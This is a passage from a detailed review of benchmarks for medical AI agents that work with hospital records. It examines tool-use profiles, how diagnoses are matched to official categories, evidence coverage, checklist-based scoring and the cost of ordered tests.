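RetroSum used an average of 0.42 million input tokens per case, compared with 0.70 million for ReSum and 2.06 million for ReAct. RetroSum adds its summary to the history instead of replacing the history with it, so the saving presumably comes from taking fewer turns. The time saved was proportionally smaller, with RetroSum taking 133 seconds per case and ReAct taking 159.

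Some agents stopped much sooner. Qwen3-30B, running in one variant of ReflecTool, finished 316 cases (60% of the set) in 10 to 20 turns. Liao and colleagues suspect that it reasoned superficially or failed to check alternative diagnoses. They may be right about many of these runs, but this variant scored 16.5 on diagnosis, compared with 9.6 for the same model in ReAct. The ampullary cancer run also took only 20 steps, yet it covered the main parts of the record.

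The number of turns therefore cannot show whether an agent stopped too early. *EHR-RobustGym* has a separate error category for voluntary premature termination, which applies when the agent chose to stop and no earlier misreading of the record explains the error. Assigning this category requires knowing what the agent still had to find.

Run length also depends on how hard the case is. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that all 19 software-repair agents it studied took more steps on harder tasks. Each agent also took more steps on the tasks it failed than on those it solved. But this relationship reversed on 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, where the successful agents took about 10% more steps.

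Software repair differs from diagnosis, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medicine, but the same confusion could easily arise. A patient with 12 active conditions needs more investigation than a patient with two, and is also harder to diagnose completely. Researchers would have to compare long and short runs on the same patient to learn whether persistence helps.

### Does a better profile mean a better agent?

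The share of an agent's calls that go to one type of tool depends on how many calls it makes to the others. Suppose one agent makes 40 calls, of which 30 go to record tools, 4 to candidate tools, 3 to table tools and 3 to inner tools. Another makes 20 calls, with 10 to record tools and the same numbers to the other types. Candidate tools receive 10% of the first agent's calls and 20% of the second's, although both agents call them 4 times.

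| | 40-call run | 20-call run |
|---|---|---|
| Record share | 75% | 50% |
| Candidate share | 10% | 20% |
| Table share | 7.5% | 15% |
| Inner share | 7.5% | 15% |

The second agent made 20 fewer record calls than the first but did exactly the same amount of matching and planning. That difference alone doubles its candidate share and its inner share. Its profile is the same whether it skipped repeat calls, which would be more efficient, or skipped the patient's scans and blood results, which would be careless.

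RetroSum shortened runs, which may explain some of the rise in its candidate share. If Liao and colleagues pooled the calls from all runs, long runs would also have influenced the profile more. A run of 100 calls would count five times as much as a run of 20, and a weak model's profile would mostly reflect the runs in which it got stuck.

The inner share also depends on the length of the run, because every completed run includes one call to the tool that submits the answer. That call is 10% of a 10-call run and 1% of a 100-call run. The other inner tool records only the reasoning that the model writes there, so a model that reasons outside the tool before each call would appear to think less than one that puts the same reasoning in a tool call.

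Profiles also depend on which tools the harness supplies. Wu and colleagues' harness has no literature search, so every model tested in it has a knowledge share of zero, and the resulting profiles can't be compared directly with those in January's paper.

In Liao and colleagues' results, higher candidate use did not always come with better diagnosis. They report higher candidate use under RetroSum across the models, but GPT-5-mini's diagnosis F1 fell from 42.7 with ReAct to 40.2 with RetroSum, and was 41.3 with stored lessons. The 2.5-point drop may be partly chance, since the paper tests differences against ReSum and not against ReAct, but even a true difference of zero would mean no improvement.

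GPT-5-mini may have had little to gain because it already used its tools well, which would fit the large gains of the Qwen models. But Grok-4.1-fast, also a strong model, gained 4.3 points from RetroSum, so more candidate use went with a gain in only one of the two strong models. If the benefit stops at some point, a higher share is better only up to that point, and the paper does not establish where it is.

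*CP-Env* (2025), a simulated hospital, gives independent evidence that tool use is a poor guide to quality. It counted how often models consulted a simulated team of specialists, PubMed or Wikipedia. The next table shows five of the nine models, all of which are now old. The accuracy column gives the share of cases where the model's first three diagnoses included the correct one.

| Model | Correct diagnosis in first three | Average consultations and searches |
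|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.8% | negligible |
| Llama-4 Scout | 39.7% | 0.70 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 35.4% | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.6% | 0.03 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 17.4% | 0.04 |

The most accurate model and the two least accurate ones in this table hardly used these tools. *CP-Env* attributes GPT-5's low use to medical knowledge it had already learned, and the weaker models' low use to a failure to recognise when they needed help. Both explanations are guesses based on the outcome. The last column alone is not enough to tell GPT-5 from Seed-OSS. The counts exclude requests for patient data, so these tools are most comparable to AgentEHR's knowledge tools rather than its record tools.

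### Measures that would make a profile more informative

Evaluations should first add the number of calls in each category. This would show that the 40-call and 20-call runs above each made four candidate calls but different numbers of record calls. Counts also need careful interpretation. *CAREAgent* (2026), a system that writes clinical orders, performed best in runs with two or three tool calls, slightly worse with none or one, and clearly worse with four to nine. The paper suggests that too many calls bring in redundant information and disrupt the model's reasoning. But the same pattern would appear if the agent made more calls on difficult cases, even if every call helped.

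The order in which an agent works also matters. An agent that reads the record and then searches the candidate list can have the same profile as one that picks a diagnosis first and then looks for support. Wu and colleagues tested one aspect of this by making agents issue all their searches at once, with the same tools and the same access to the record. On their questions about text records, F1 was lower than when the agents could search in rounds, by 5.4 points for Claude Opus 5 and 1.7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

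In one of their cases, the agent's first round of searches showed that the patient had been taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, and that a CT scan was pending. The agent then requested the CT report, which described a large bleed in the brain, and predicted a drug that reverses the anticoagulant. The version that had to plan every search in advance never requested the report and predicted the anticoagulant, which is dangerous for a patient with such a bleed. Both versions used record tools, but the first had the advantage of choosing a search based on an earlier result.

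A measure of coverage records how much of the relevant material the agent opened. Wu and colleagues report the share of available tables that their trained model opened, which is easy to compute, but a table may hold nothing useful for the case. *ClinVerse* (2026) instead counts how many of a case's initially hidden laboratory, microbiology and radiology findings the agent retrieves, with a separate score for abnormal findings. Repeated requests for the same result do not raise the score.

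Good coverage does not show whether the agent used the results. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates agents that skip a necessary tool from agents that call it and ignore what it returns. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in medicine and four other fields. Some tasks require a value that the model would be unlikely to guess, so a wrong value in the answer reveals that the model did not use the result. Others supply the same tools but need none of them. The best of 19 models used its tools cleanly in 86.33% of tasks. On the tasks that needed no tool, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two older models of similar size, differed by 89 percentage points. The main reason was that the Llama models called tools whether or not they needed them, which would look like diligence in a profile of tool calls.

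AgentEHR could usefully add a count of what each category of call contributed. In the ampullary cancer run, the agent put several suspected conditions into one candidate search. That call made up 5% of the profile, yet it returned at least eight of the ten diagnoses in the final answer. If the agent had searched for each condition separately, the share of candidate searches would have been several times higher, with the same result. The profile also gives equal weight to two record calls that differed just as much in what they contributed. According to the condensed log, one request for laboratory data returned 93,885 records, and the next call picked out the few abnormal values that mattered.

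A program could compute this contribution for candidate tools from the trajectory, by checking which of the returned names appear in the answer. The contribution of record tools is harder to compute, because someone first has to decide which findings are relevant to the diagnosis.

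## Does the agent's answer belong to the list of valid diagnoses?

Doctors describe the same disease in many ways, which makes free-text diagnoses hard to score automatically. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* compared almost 983,000 diagnoses that doctors had written in discharge summaries with the titles of the ICD codes for the same stays. Only 4.32% matched a title exactly. Expanding common abbreviations, such as HTN for hypertension, and deleting filler such as "unspecified" raised the share to 15.79%. A looser comparison of the words in each phrase raised it to 44.87%.

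Doctors who checked a sample found 97.1% of the extracted diagnoses correct, so extraction errors can't explain the low figures. Some diagnoses may have had no matching code, but many failures came from wording, such as when a doctor's short phrase corresponded to several codes. A scoring program that accepted only ICD titles would therefore reject most of the diagnoses the hospital's doctors wrote.

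AgentEHR avoids the problem by requiring the agent to answer with names from a fixed list of 283 diagnosis categories. Scoring then only requires comparing two sets of names. The agent has to find the official name for each disease it suspects, a step called candidate grounding.

### From a doctor's phrase to an official category

AgentEHR has three tools for searching the list. A keyword search returns the names that contain a given word. Fuzzy matching returns names with similar spelling, which helps with variants such as "anaemia" and "anemia". The third tool compares meanings using BioLORD-2023, a biomedical model that turns a phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Phrases with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The tool returns the official names whose embeddings are closest to the query's, each with a similarity score.

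Liao and colleagues describe these methods as a sequence that compares meanings only when matching by spelling fails. In practice, the agent chooses which tool to call, and in the ampullary cancer case it went straight to the third.

One of its queries was "ivc thrombosis", the clot in the inferior vena cava, which is a vein. A keyword search for "thrombosis" would have found the category "Aortic and peripheral arterial embolism or thrombosis", which covers arteries. The search by meaning returned "Phlebitis; thrombophlebitis and thromboembolism" with a score of 0.592. This category was one of the patient's reference labels, although it shares no whole word with the query.

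The nearest match can also be clinically wrong. For "barbiturate dependence", the highest-scoring category was "Alcohol-related disorders", at 0.580. Barbiturates are sedatives, and dependence on them belongs under "Substance-related disorders", so an agent that accepted the top result would have named the wrong substance. The embedding model probably placed the two terms close together because alcohol and barbiturates have similar effects and withdrawal symptoms.

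The agent lost a mark because of the same kind of error in the ampullary cancer case. The search matched "ampullary carcinoma" to "Cancer of pancreas", with a score of 0.574, instead of "Cancer of other GI organs; peritoneum".

The similarity score is little help in detecting such errors. The correct match for the clot scored only 0.012 higher than the wrong match for barbiturates, so a cut-off high enough to reject the errors would nearly reject the correct match too. Three examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that the top result needs checking.

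One of RetroSum's stored lessons, however, encourages the agent to choose the highest-scoring match, which means treating the similarity of two phrases as evidence about a patient. In the barbiturate case, the agent had answered "Substance-related disorders", and the lesson describes this as a mistake because the top match was "Alcohol-related disorders". That diagnosis was among the reference labels, but the evidence for it was the patient's blood alcohol level of 83 mg/dL. The lesson also mislabels the code F17200 as cocaine-related, when it stands for nicotine dependence.

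### Does skipping the search make an answer invalid?

Liao and colleagues record a "No Candidate Tool" error when the agent never calls any of the three search tools. They write that this omission "guarantees" an answer with no valid entry in the list. They report that this error and repetitive behaviour dominated the failed runs, but give no rate for either in their discussion.

In their example, the agent spent about 100 steps searching the records of a woman who had undergone partial lung removal, then answered with lung cancer, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax (air around the lung), chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and a description of the operation. None of these is worded as an official category. The official name for lung cancer is "Cancer of bronchus; lung", while pleural effusion and pneumothorax share the category "Pleurisy; pneumothorax; pulmonary collapse".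 If the scorer requires official names, this answer gets no marks even if every diagnosis is right.

The agent submitted that answer at step 101, after using all 100 turns the benchmark allows. It probably never searched the list because it was stuck in the records until it reached the limit. If this happens often, the two most common types of error are partly the same failure counted twice.

The guarantee is too strong, because an agent can produce an official name in other ways. Some names are ordinary medical phrases, such as "Abdominal pain" and "Thyroid disorders", which an agent could easily write by chance. The scheme is also public, so a model may remember the more unusual names from its training.

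The patient's file may also contain official names, because it can include earlier hospital stays whose diagnosis codes Liao and colleagues had already converted to CCS categories. The stored lessons are another source. Those from the barbiturate case mention "Headache; including migraine" and "Poisoning by psychotropic agents", so an agent that receives them sees official names before it calls any tool.

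The ampullary cancer run suggests that agents sometimes supply valid names without getting them from a search. According to the condensed log, which may omit some results, the agent's only candidate search returned eight of the ten diagnoses in its final answer. The other two, "Abdominal pain" and "Other gastrointestinal disorders", are also official names, and the second was correct.

The score also depends on how strictly the program compares names. The published formula counts the names that appear in both the answer and the reference set, and the instructions forbid codes or extra information in an answer. But the printed reference list in this case has "Mood disorder", while the agent answered "Mood disorders". The published precision of 0.70 is possible only if that pair counted as a match, so either the scorer allows small differences or the printed list contains a typo. Allowing small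 differences would weaken the guarantee further, since the scorer could accept a name that the agent had recalled only approximately.

A single run that earned marks without a candidate search would disprove the guarantee. Liao and colleagues chart errors for both successful and unsuccessful runs, but they discuss only the unsuccessful ones and do not say what F1 score counts as success. Errors in successful runs would not be surprising, because an agent may make a mistake and later correct it. *EHR-RobustGym*, which analysed 12,096 trajectories from six models, includes successful runs in its error counts for this reason. But an agent can't correct a "No Candidate Tool" error in AgentEHR, because that error is defined over the whole run. Any correct answer in such a run must have come from somewhere other than the search.

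An agent can also avoid the error by searching just once. If it looked up "anaemia" and then wrote nine other diagnoses in its own words, it would pass this check with a largely invalid answer. The error is still a useful sign that the agent ignored an instruction, because the task prompt tells it to use the list. But a program can check whether an answer is valid by looking up each name among the 283.

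### Supplying the list in the prompt

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* gives the agent the names of all 19 possible diseases, so it doesn't have to search for them. The agent also receives the patient's demographics and the complaint recorded at triage. It then has up to ten rounds of tool calls, after which the harness prompts it to stop and name a diagnosis.

The agent gives its answer on a line that starts "Final diagnosis:". A program checks whether that line contains the correct name, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Since the agent has seen the names, it should rarely lose marks for wording. However, the check would reject "Acute decompensated heart failure", a standard medical term, because it does not contain the benchmark's name, "Heart failure exacerbation". Unless the harness has further safeguards, it would also accept a line that named two diseases if one of them was right.

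Accuracy ranged from 51.3% for Qwen3.5 2B, a very small model, to 87.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Always naming the most frequent disease would score 7.3%, so the agents did more than guess blindly. However, a short list of valid diagnoses makes an informed guess much easier.

Aseptic meningitis, for example, is the only brain infection or inflammation among the 19 diagnoses. An agent that reads about a headache, fever and a stiff neck can choose it without requesting the spinal fluid results. In a hospital, those results matter because the patient might have bacterial meningitis, which can kill within hours but is not on the list. Similarly, for chest pain, the list includes myocardial infarction but not aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

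The benchmark's laboratory data are consistent with this concern. For pancreatitis, *MIMIC-Note-Extract* checked whether agents obtained at least one result in each relevant group, such as pancreatic enzymes and markers of inflammation. When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite switched from minimal to high reasoning, its average number of tool calls fell from 7.21 to 3.73, and the share of pancreatitis cases with complete coverage fell from 78.7% to 47.1%. Yet its accuracy across all 19 diseases rose from 81.9% to 84.2%. The list may have made up for some of the missing tests, but better reasoning could have done the same. Running the same agents with and without the list would help separate the two explanations.

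The list also has no "none of these" option. Every patient in the benchmark has one of the 19 listed diseases, so rejecting all 19 is never correct, and the score doesn't measure how an agent would handle a patient with a different disease. Adding that option, along with some patients whose disease is not on the list, would test this, because an agent that always picks the closest name would lose marks.

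AgentEHR's list is far longer and covers most of medicine, so it gives fewer clues about a particular patient. But in another of the benchmark's tasks, a short list can inflate the score even though the agent has to search it. The MIMIC-III version of the ward-transfer task has five possible wards and one correct answer, and its instructions ask for several plausible wards. An agent that knew nothing about the patient could list all five and get an F1 of 2 × 1/(5 + 1), or 33.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. Qwen3-30B scored 32.7 with ReAct and only 36.9 in the best of its eight set-ups.

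### Letting a judge read free text

AgentClinic, which simulates a consultation, has no list of valid diagnoses, so its moderator model judges the agent's free-text diagnosis. The agent gets no clues from a list and should not lose marks for wording a correct diagnosis unusually.

It is hard to decide how close an answer must be to the correct diagnosis to count. Suppose an agent answers "pancreatic cancer" for the man with cancer of the ampulla. A strict judge would mark this wrong because the tumour began in a different place, but a lenient judge might accept it because the pancreas and ampulla are adjacent and surgeons often treat both cancers with the same operation. With a fixed list, the same decision applies to every agent, even though it is sometimes a bad one. Judges have to decide case by case, so part of the difference between two published scores may come from the judges.

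Human judges also differ in how strict they are. Doctors checked the medication lists that software had extracted from clinical notes in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*. When a note left out a drug's strength, one doctor routinely marked the entry as ambiguous while others approved it, although they agreed that the software had captured everything in the note. Judging whether two diagnoses are equivalent probably leaves at least as much room for disagreement.

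### Was the right label never found, or found and rejected?

An F1 score doesn't show where candidate grounding went wrong. Let *C* be the candidate space, *R* the set of names that the agent's candidate searches returned, *Y* its answer and *Y*\* the reference labels. The share of valid labels is

|*Y* ∩ *C*|/|*Y*|,

the proportion of the agent's answers that are on the official list. Whether the agent searched before answering is a simple yes or no. A more informative version is |*Y* ∩ *R*|/|*Y*|, the proportion of its answers that a search had returned.

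For each reference label the agent missed, an evaluator can then check whether it is in *R*. If it is, the agent retrieved the right label but did not choose it. If not, the agent either never searched for that condition or searched for it and got the wrong results. The measures give these results for the ampullary cancer run as published.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers that are valid labels | 10 of 10 |
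| Answers that are correct | 7 of 10 |
| Answers that the search had returned | 8 of 10 |
| Missed labels that the search had returned | 0 of 6 |
| Missed labels that the search had not returned | 6 of 6 |

The agent's answer included every category that the search returned. If the log is complete, the similarity model in effect determined most of the final diagnoses, including the wrong cancer. Choosing more carefully among the eight results could have removed wrong answers, but the agent needed different searches to find any of the labels it missed. For example, it had seen the man's low sodium level, but the log contains no search that led to "Fluid and electrolyte disorders".

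*SearchAuditor* (2026) makes a similar distinction for search agents outside medicine. It labels a failure a "Search Coverage Gap" if the agent never sought or inspected the decisive evidence, and "Candidate Mismanagement" if the agent found possible answers but tracked or compared them badly. It assigns one main cause to each failed run and discards runs in which several errors were equally important. This method would not suit AgentEHR, where a patient has 12 labels on average and an agent can miss each one for a different reason. Assigning a cause to each missed label would avoid the problem.

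Evaluators also need to distinguish a wrong label from an answer that the software couldn't read. In one of Liao and colleagues' cases, the agent tried to ground its diagnoses by searching the candidate list with over a thousand keywords, but it wrote the request inside the tool that submits the final answer. Because of this format error, the harness ended the run and found no valid prediction. *EHR-Complex* (2026), another benchmark for medical agents, has separate categories for errors in looking up medical codes and errors in the format of the answer.

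Combining failure categories can hide whether an agent's answer was invalid. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tests agents with unreliable tools, separately records whether the final answer is valid. But its "Early Abandonment" category, which makes up 26.7% of failed runs, includes both agents that stopped early and agents that returned invalid answers. An agent that stopped early may need to investigate further, while one that returned an invalid answer may only need to reword it.

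### Wording, validity and support

A sound diagnosis can be marked wrong because of its wording, as "Lung cancer" would be under a strict reading of AgentEHR's rules. To estimate how many marks agents lose through wording alone, evaluators could score every answer twice, once as the agent wrote it and once after a program has mapped each phrase to the closest official name, and compare the two scores.

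Results on drug names suggest that the method of matching names could make a large difference. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* compared the medications listed in discharge summaries with those emergency staff had recorded for the same admissions. Only 44.72% of the names matched after basic tidying. The figure rose to 74.25% when the comparison used each drug's active ingredient from RxNorm, a standard vocabulary. The remaining mismatches are not all mapping failures, because the two lists can include different drugs.

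Diagnoses are harder to map than drugs because disease categories overlap and have less clear boundaries. A program that used the same similarity search as AgentEHR's agents would map "barbiturate dependence" to an alcohol disorder. A clinician would have to check a sample of the mappings before anyone relied on the second score.

Mapping cannot correct a valid label that the patient's record does not support. In the barbiturate case, the agent also answered "Poisoning by psychotropic agents", because a drug screen had detected tricyclics, a group of antidepressants. The name is on the official list, so it passes every check of validity. But a doctor would also expect a positive screen in a patient who takes the drug as prescribed, and the stored lesson itself records that the patient had no symptoms of an overdose. An evaluator can find this error only by comparing the diagnosis with the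 patient's symptoms and treatment.

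## Does the agent collect the evidence the diagnosis needs?

For acute pancreatitis, researchers can name the decisive evidence in advance. In Bao and colleagues' study, accuracy collapsed when they withheld the pancreatic enzyme results, but withholding the scans made no difference. This is harder for most diagnoses in a hospital record. A patient in AgentEHR has about 3,000 records and a dozen diagnoses, and nobody has marked which records bear on which diagnosis. Evaluators therefore use less direct methods. Some vary how a model gets the record and compare the scores, while others ask clinicians to list what a proper investigation must include.

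### The same questions with four kinds of access

Wu and colleagues compared four ways of giving a model its evidence, using 1,800 questions from an older benchmark, EHR-Bench, about MIMIC-IV patients. With curated input, a fixed rule selects up to 100 events from the previous 24 hours for the model. With the full record, the prompt contains everything up to the time of the question, minus the oldest entries if the text exceeds a 100,000-token window. In one-round retrieval, the model must send all its searches together and answer from the results. In many-round retrieval, it reads each result before choosing the next search, typically over 5 to 10 rounds. Another 989 questions also involve chest X-rays. The scores are F1 from 0 to 100.

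| Access to the record | Opus 5, text | GPT-5.6 Sol, text | Opus 5, with X-rays | GPT-5.6 Sol, with X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated input | 61.7 | 57.8 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Full record in the prompt | 62.6 | 59.6 | 66.6 | 60.3 |
| One round of searches | 58.5 | 57.6 | 62.6 | 61.2 |
| Many rounds of searches | 63.9 | 59.3 | 68.8 | 62.5 |

On the text questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 2.2 points higher when it searched in many rounds than when it was given curated input, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.5 points higher. These gains are small but probably not due to chance. Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol four more times in both set-ups, and its average gain across all five runs was 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). The gains were larger on questions about the patient's next diagnoses, at 8.3 points for Opus 5 and 3.0 for Sol. The overall gains are smaller because 720 of the questions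 only ask for a yes or no about risks such as death or readmission, and the models answered those about equally well whether they searched or used the curated events.

Curated input is a fairly weak baseline, though. A rule that keeps only the last 24 hours of data will drop a scan from three days ago, however important it was, so it is easier to beat than a clinician's selection. This may explain why the result is the opposite of that in Hager and colleagues' 2024 study, where models scored 11 to 13 points lower when they had to request the findings themselves than when they were given all the relevant ones. The result also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 all scored 1 to 3 points lower when they searched for themselves on the text questions about what would happen next to the patient.

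Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains come from searching in rounds, not from access to more of the record. The results for Opus 5 support this, since the full record added less than a point to its score. But on text questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.6 with the full record in its prompt and 59.3 when it searched, so wider access alone can explain that model's whole gain over curated input.

The length of the record helps to explain the difference. On records of more than 250,000 tokens, which are far too long to fit in the prompt, searching beat the full-record set-up by 2.1 points for Opus 5 and 1.3 for Sol. On shorter records, Sol did slightly better with the record in its prompt. Searching therefore has more to offer for a patient with years of hospital admissions than for a new patient with a short record.

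The drop from many rounds to one has a clearer cause. In the brain-bleed case described earlier, the agent limited to one round had to plan every search in advance, so it missed the CT report and predicted the anticoagulant. F1 counts that answer as one wrong label, the same as a wrong vitamin supplement, although giving this patient an anticoagulant could have been fatal. The case is evidence against planning all the searches in advance, but not for or against long prompts, because a model given the full record would presumably have had the CT report.

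In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to use evidence that was in its long prompt. It had to predict which hospital unit a patient would go to next. The patient had come in with a similar orthopaedic problem two weeks before, and the record named the unit that admitted them. This entry was about a quarter of the way through the prompt, but the model answered with a phrase from near the end that was not a care unit. When it searched instead, it found that the transfer was still pending, widened its date range and retrieved the earlier admission.

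One-round and multi-round agents also differ in more than the order of their searches. An agent with 5 to 10 rounds has more chances to reason and can correct a query that returned nothing. These advantages may explain some of the gap, so the gap is best read as the value of the whole loop.

### What a small model learned from a stronger one

Wu and colleagues trained the small model ClinSeek-35B-A3B to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol, using 2,628 of Sol's trajectories on AgentEHR's training questions. After training, its average F1 on 500 test questions rose from 19.5 to 35.6, and the way it searched also changed.

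| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the patient's tables read | 36% | 72% |
| Questions in which it read imaging or discharge notes | 12% | 74% |
| Follow-up reads that looked for specific values | 13% | 36% |
| Record-reading calls before it first searched the answer list | 4.4 | 15.7 |
| Questions in which it wrote a complex database query | 0.8% | 53.4% |

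The trained model appears to investigate more thoroughly. Its recall rose from 31.1 to 53.3, as we would expect if it read more of the record. Its precision also rose, from 18.6 to 32.4, so the gain in recall did not come simply from listing more answers.

Reading more notes or more tables may have caused the improvement, but all these habits changed together in a single training run, as did other things that the table leaves out. The training examples included Sol's reasoning and final answers, from which the small model could have learned which categories the hospital's coders tend to use and how many labels a typical patient has. Either lesson would raise F1 without any better use of the evidence. Wu and colleagues kept trajectories that ended with an answer and were not too long. They describe no filter for correct answers, so the small model may have copied some poor searches too. They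 acknowledge that the teacher's trajectories may contain redundant calls.

The rise in note reading is particularly hard to interpret, because on diagnosis questions the notes may include a discharge summary that already gives the answer. To separate these explanations, researchers could block the trained model's access to notes, then restore the notes and cap the number of tables it may open, and measure how far F1 falls each time. Comparing questions on which the model happened to read many notes with those on which it read few would give much weaker evidence, because patients with complicated illnesses have more notes to read.

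### A checklist for each patient

Checking whether an agent collected the right evidence, and not just how much it read, requires someone to specify that evidence. In *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), clinicians did this for 333 invented patients. A language model plays the patient, and the agent has 32 turns to ask questions, call tools and record a diagnosis. The agent cannot see the scoring key, which for a typical case lists five tools it must call and four topics it must ask about.

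The score for a case is

*s* = *D* × *W* × *A* × 1[*H* = 1].

*D* is 1 if the diagnosis is correct and 0 otherwise. *W* is 1 if the agent called every required tool. *A* is 1 if the details of its actions met the clinician's conditions, such as which body region to scan. *H* is the share of the required topics that the agent raised, and the last term is 1 only if it raised all of them, so a single omission reduces the score to zero. Fang and colleagues tested 31 models, including these six.

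| Model | Correct diagnosis | All required tools called | Required topics raised, average | Everything passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.2% | 36.6% | 90.8% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.4% | 13.8% | 87.8% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% | 3.6% |

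Across all 31 models, the average falls from 73.6% for diagnosis alone to 13.4% for the combined score. A model can often reach the right diagnosis without completing the required tools. GPT-5.3-Codex scored only six points below Opus 5 on diagnosis, but it completed the required tools in fewer than one case in eleven.

The score falls so far partly because an agent must meet every requirement to pass a case. If Opus 5 called each required tool 85% of the time, it would call all five in 0.85⁵, or 44%, of cases, which matches its actual result. An agent that raises each topic 90% of the time will raise all four in 66% of cases. Multiplying these two figures by Opus 5's diagnostic accuracy gives a combined score of 26%, close to the 29.4% that Fang and colleagues found. An agent can therefore do most of what the clinicians asked in nearly every case and still fail about 70% of cases.

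That may be too harsh, depending on what the agent left out. An agent that skips the one test that could reveal a heart attack should fail. But the benchmark's tools also include referrals, prescriptions and follow-up plans, so an agent could fail the tool requirement for an omission that doesn't affect the diagnosis. Weighting each requirement by the consequences of missing it would make the score more informative, but the clinicians would have to agree on the weights.

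The tool requirement also does not fully measure evidence collection, because the software checks only that the names of the required tools appear in the log. Ordering a blood test returns an acknowledgement but not, by itself, a result, and a missing vital sign comes back as a fixed default value. Only 132 of the 3,550 combinations of case and tool return a prepared result for a specific diagnostic study. An agent can therefore satisfy a requirement without learning anything about the patient, which may be one reason models often name the right disease without making the required calls.

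The turn limit accounts for some of the omissions. On a subset of 50 cases, Fang and colleagues raised the limit from 32 steps to 45. Grok 4.7 then completed the required tool calls in 80% of cases instead of 46%, and its combined score rose from 22% to 50%, while its diagnostic accuracy stayed at 78%. Under the lower limit, it had apparently run out of turns after working out the diagnosis. The four other models gained only 2 to 6 points, which could be chance. Grok's score fell back to 30% with no limit, so part of its gain was probably chance too.

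DeepSeek V4 Pro diagnosed 63.9% of the patients correctly when it received the intake information in one message, but only 29.4% in conversation. Missing history is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the model raised almost as many of the required topics as Opus 5 did. It may have lost track of the conversation or failed to record its diagnosis properly. GPT-5.4, by contrast, was 12.9 points more accurate in conversation than with the intake information alone.

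### Too few tests and too many

Premature closure, the fault of the invented agent B that diagnosed pancreatitis from the complaint alone, is something a harness can try to prevent. Zeng, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *EviDx*, require an agent to report a probability *pᵢ* for each disease it is considering. Their harness then computes two quantities whenever the agent tries to finish:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

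*V* = (sections of the record opened)/(sections available).

The entropy *H* is high when the agent is undecided and low when it strongly favours one disease. The harness accepts the diagnosis only if *H* is below one threshold and *V* is above another, and it relaxes both thresholds as the run gets longer.

If agent B gave pancreatitis a probability of 95% and cholecystitis 5%, its entropy would be 0.29, compared with 1 for an even split, so it would easily pass a test of confidence. But because it has opened nothing in the record, *V* would still be 0 and the harness would send it back. This safeguard is sensible because a confident agent is the most likely to stop early.

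However, *V* counts sections regardless of their content. Agent B could pass the threshold by opening the family history and the medication list without ever seeing the lipase result. The rule can also require unnecessary steps when a patient's first test has already settled the diagnosis. Checking whether the agent looked for evidence that distinguishes its two leading diagnoses would be closer to what a careful doctor does, but harder to automate.

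Record-based benchmarks such as AgentEHR can't measure the opposite fault, over-testing, because the tests have already happened. An agent that opens every scan report on file uses some computing time and may be distracted by irrelevant text, but it exposes nobody to radiation. KlinikeBench lets agents order tests, but its combined score may reward ordering too many. A case offers about 11 tools on average and requires about 6. An agent that called all 11 would always meet the tool requirement and still have room for the ten turns with the patient that the benchmark allows, unless one of the clinician's conditions on actions ruled this out.

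In a hospital, excess tests do harm even if each one is safe. Laboratories commonly set the normal range for a blood test so that it includes 95% of healthy people. If a healthy person has 20 unrelated tests, the chance that at least one falls outside its range is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Someone has to follow up the abnormal result, perhaps with a scan or a biopsy that the patient did not need.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025 preprint; published in *Science* in 2026) introduced SDBench, a benchmark that reports an agent's diagnostic accuracy together with the cost of the tests it orders. According to the project page, *SDBench*, by the same group, the agent starts with a brief summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. At each turn it asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis. A second program, the gatekeeper, has the full case and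 supplies the answers. A judge then rates the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counts as correct. The cases come from published reports of patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and from MIMIC hospital records, with five invented cases for trying out the software.

If the agent orders a test that the patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. In evaluations that use old records, an agent told that no result exists can infer that the patient's doctors saw no need for the test. Made-up results remove this clue and also allow the benchmark to charge for unnecessary tests. But nobody knows what the real result would have been, so an invented finding may steer the agent towards or away from the right diagnosis.

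The 2025 preprint attracted attention for its results with MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's researchers claimed it was four times as accurate as experienced physicians on difficult cases, and costs fell by nearly 70%. Newer models have since replaced the 2025 models behind these claims. The percentage saving also depends on the baseline, since a system could cost far less than a model that orders tests freely and about the same as a doctor. Cases that a medical journal chooses to publish are also unlike most admissions. An expensive test is more likely to be worth its price when the disease is rare and the obvious explanations have already been ruled out.

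Reporting accuracy and cost separately leaves the reader to decide whether higher accuracy is worth the extra cost. Suppose one agent is correct in 80% of cases at an average cost of $3,000, and another is correct in 82% at $8,000. For every 100 patients, the second agent makes two more correct diagnoses and spends $500,000 more, or $250,000 per additional correct diagnosis. That might be reasonable if the extra diagnoses were treatable cancers, but wasteful if they were mild infections that would clear up anyway. Costs in dollars also leave out some harms. A cheap procedure may be painful or risky, and a patient may get worse while waiting a week for an inexpensive test.

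### Evidence that the agent found but did not use

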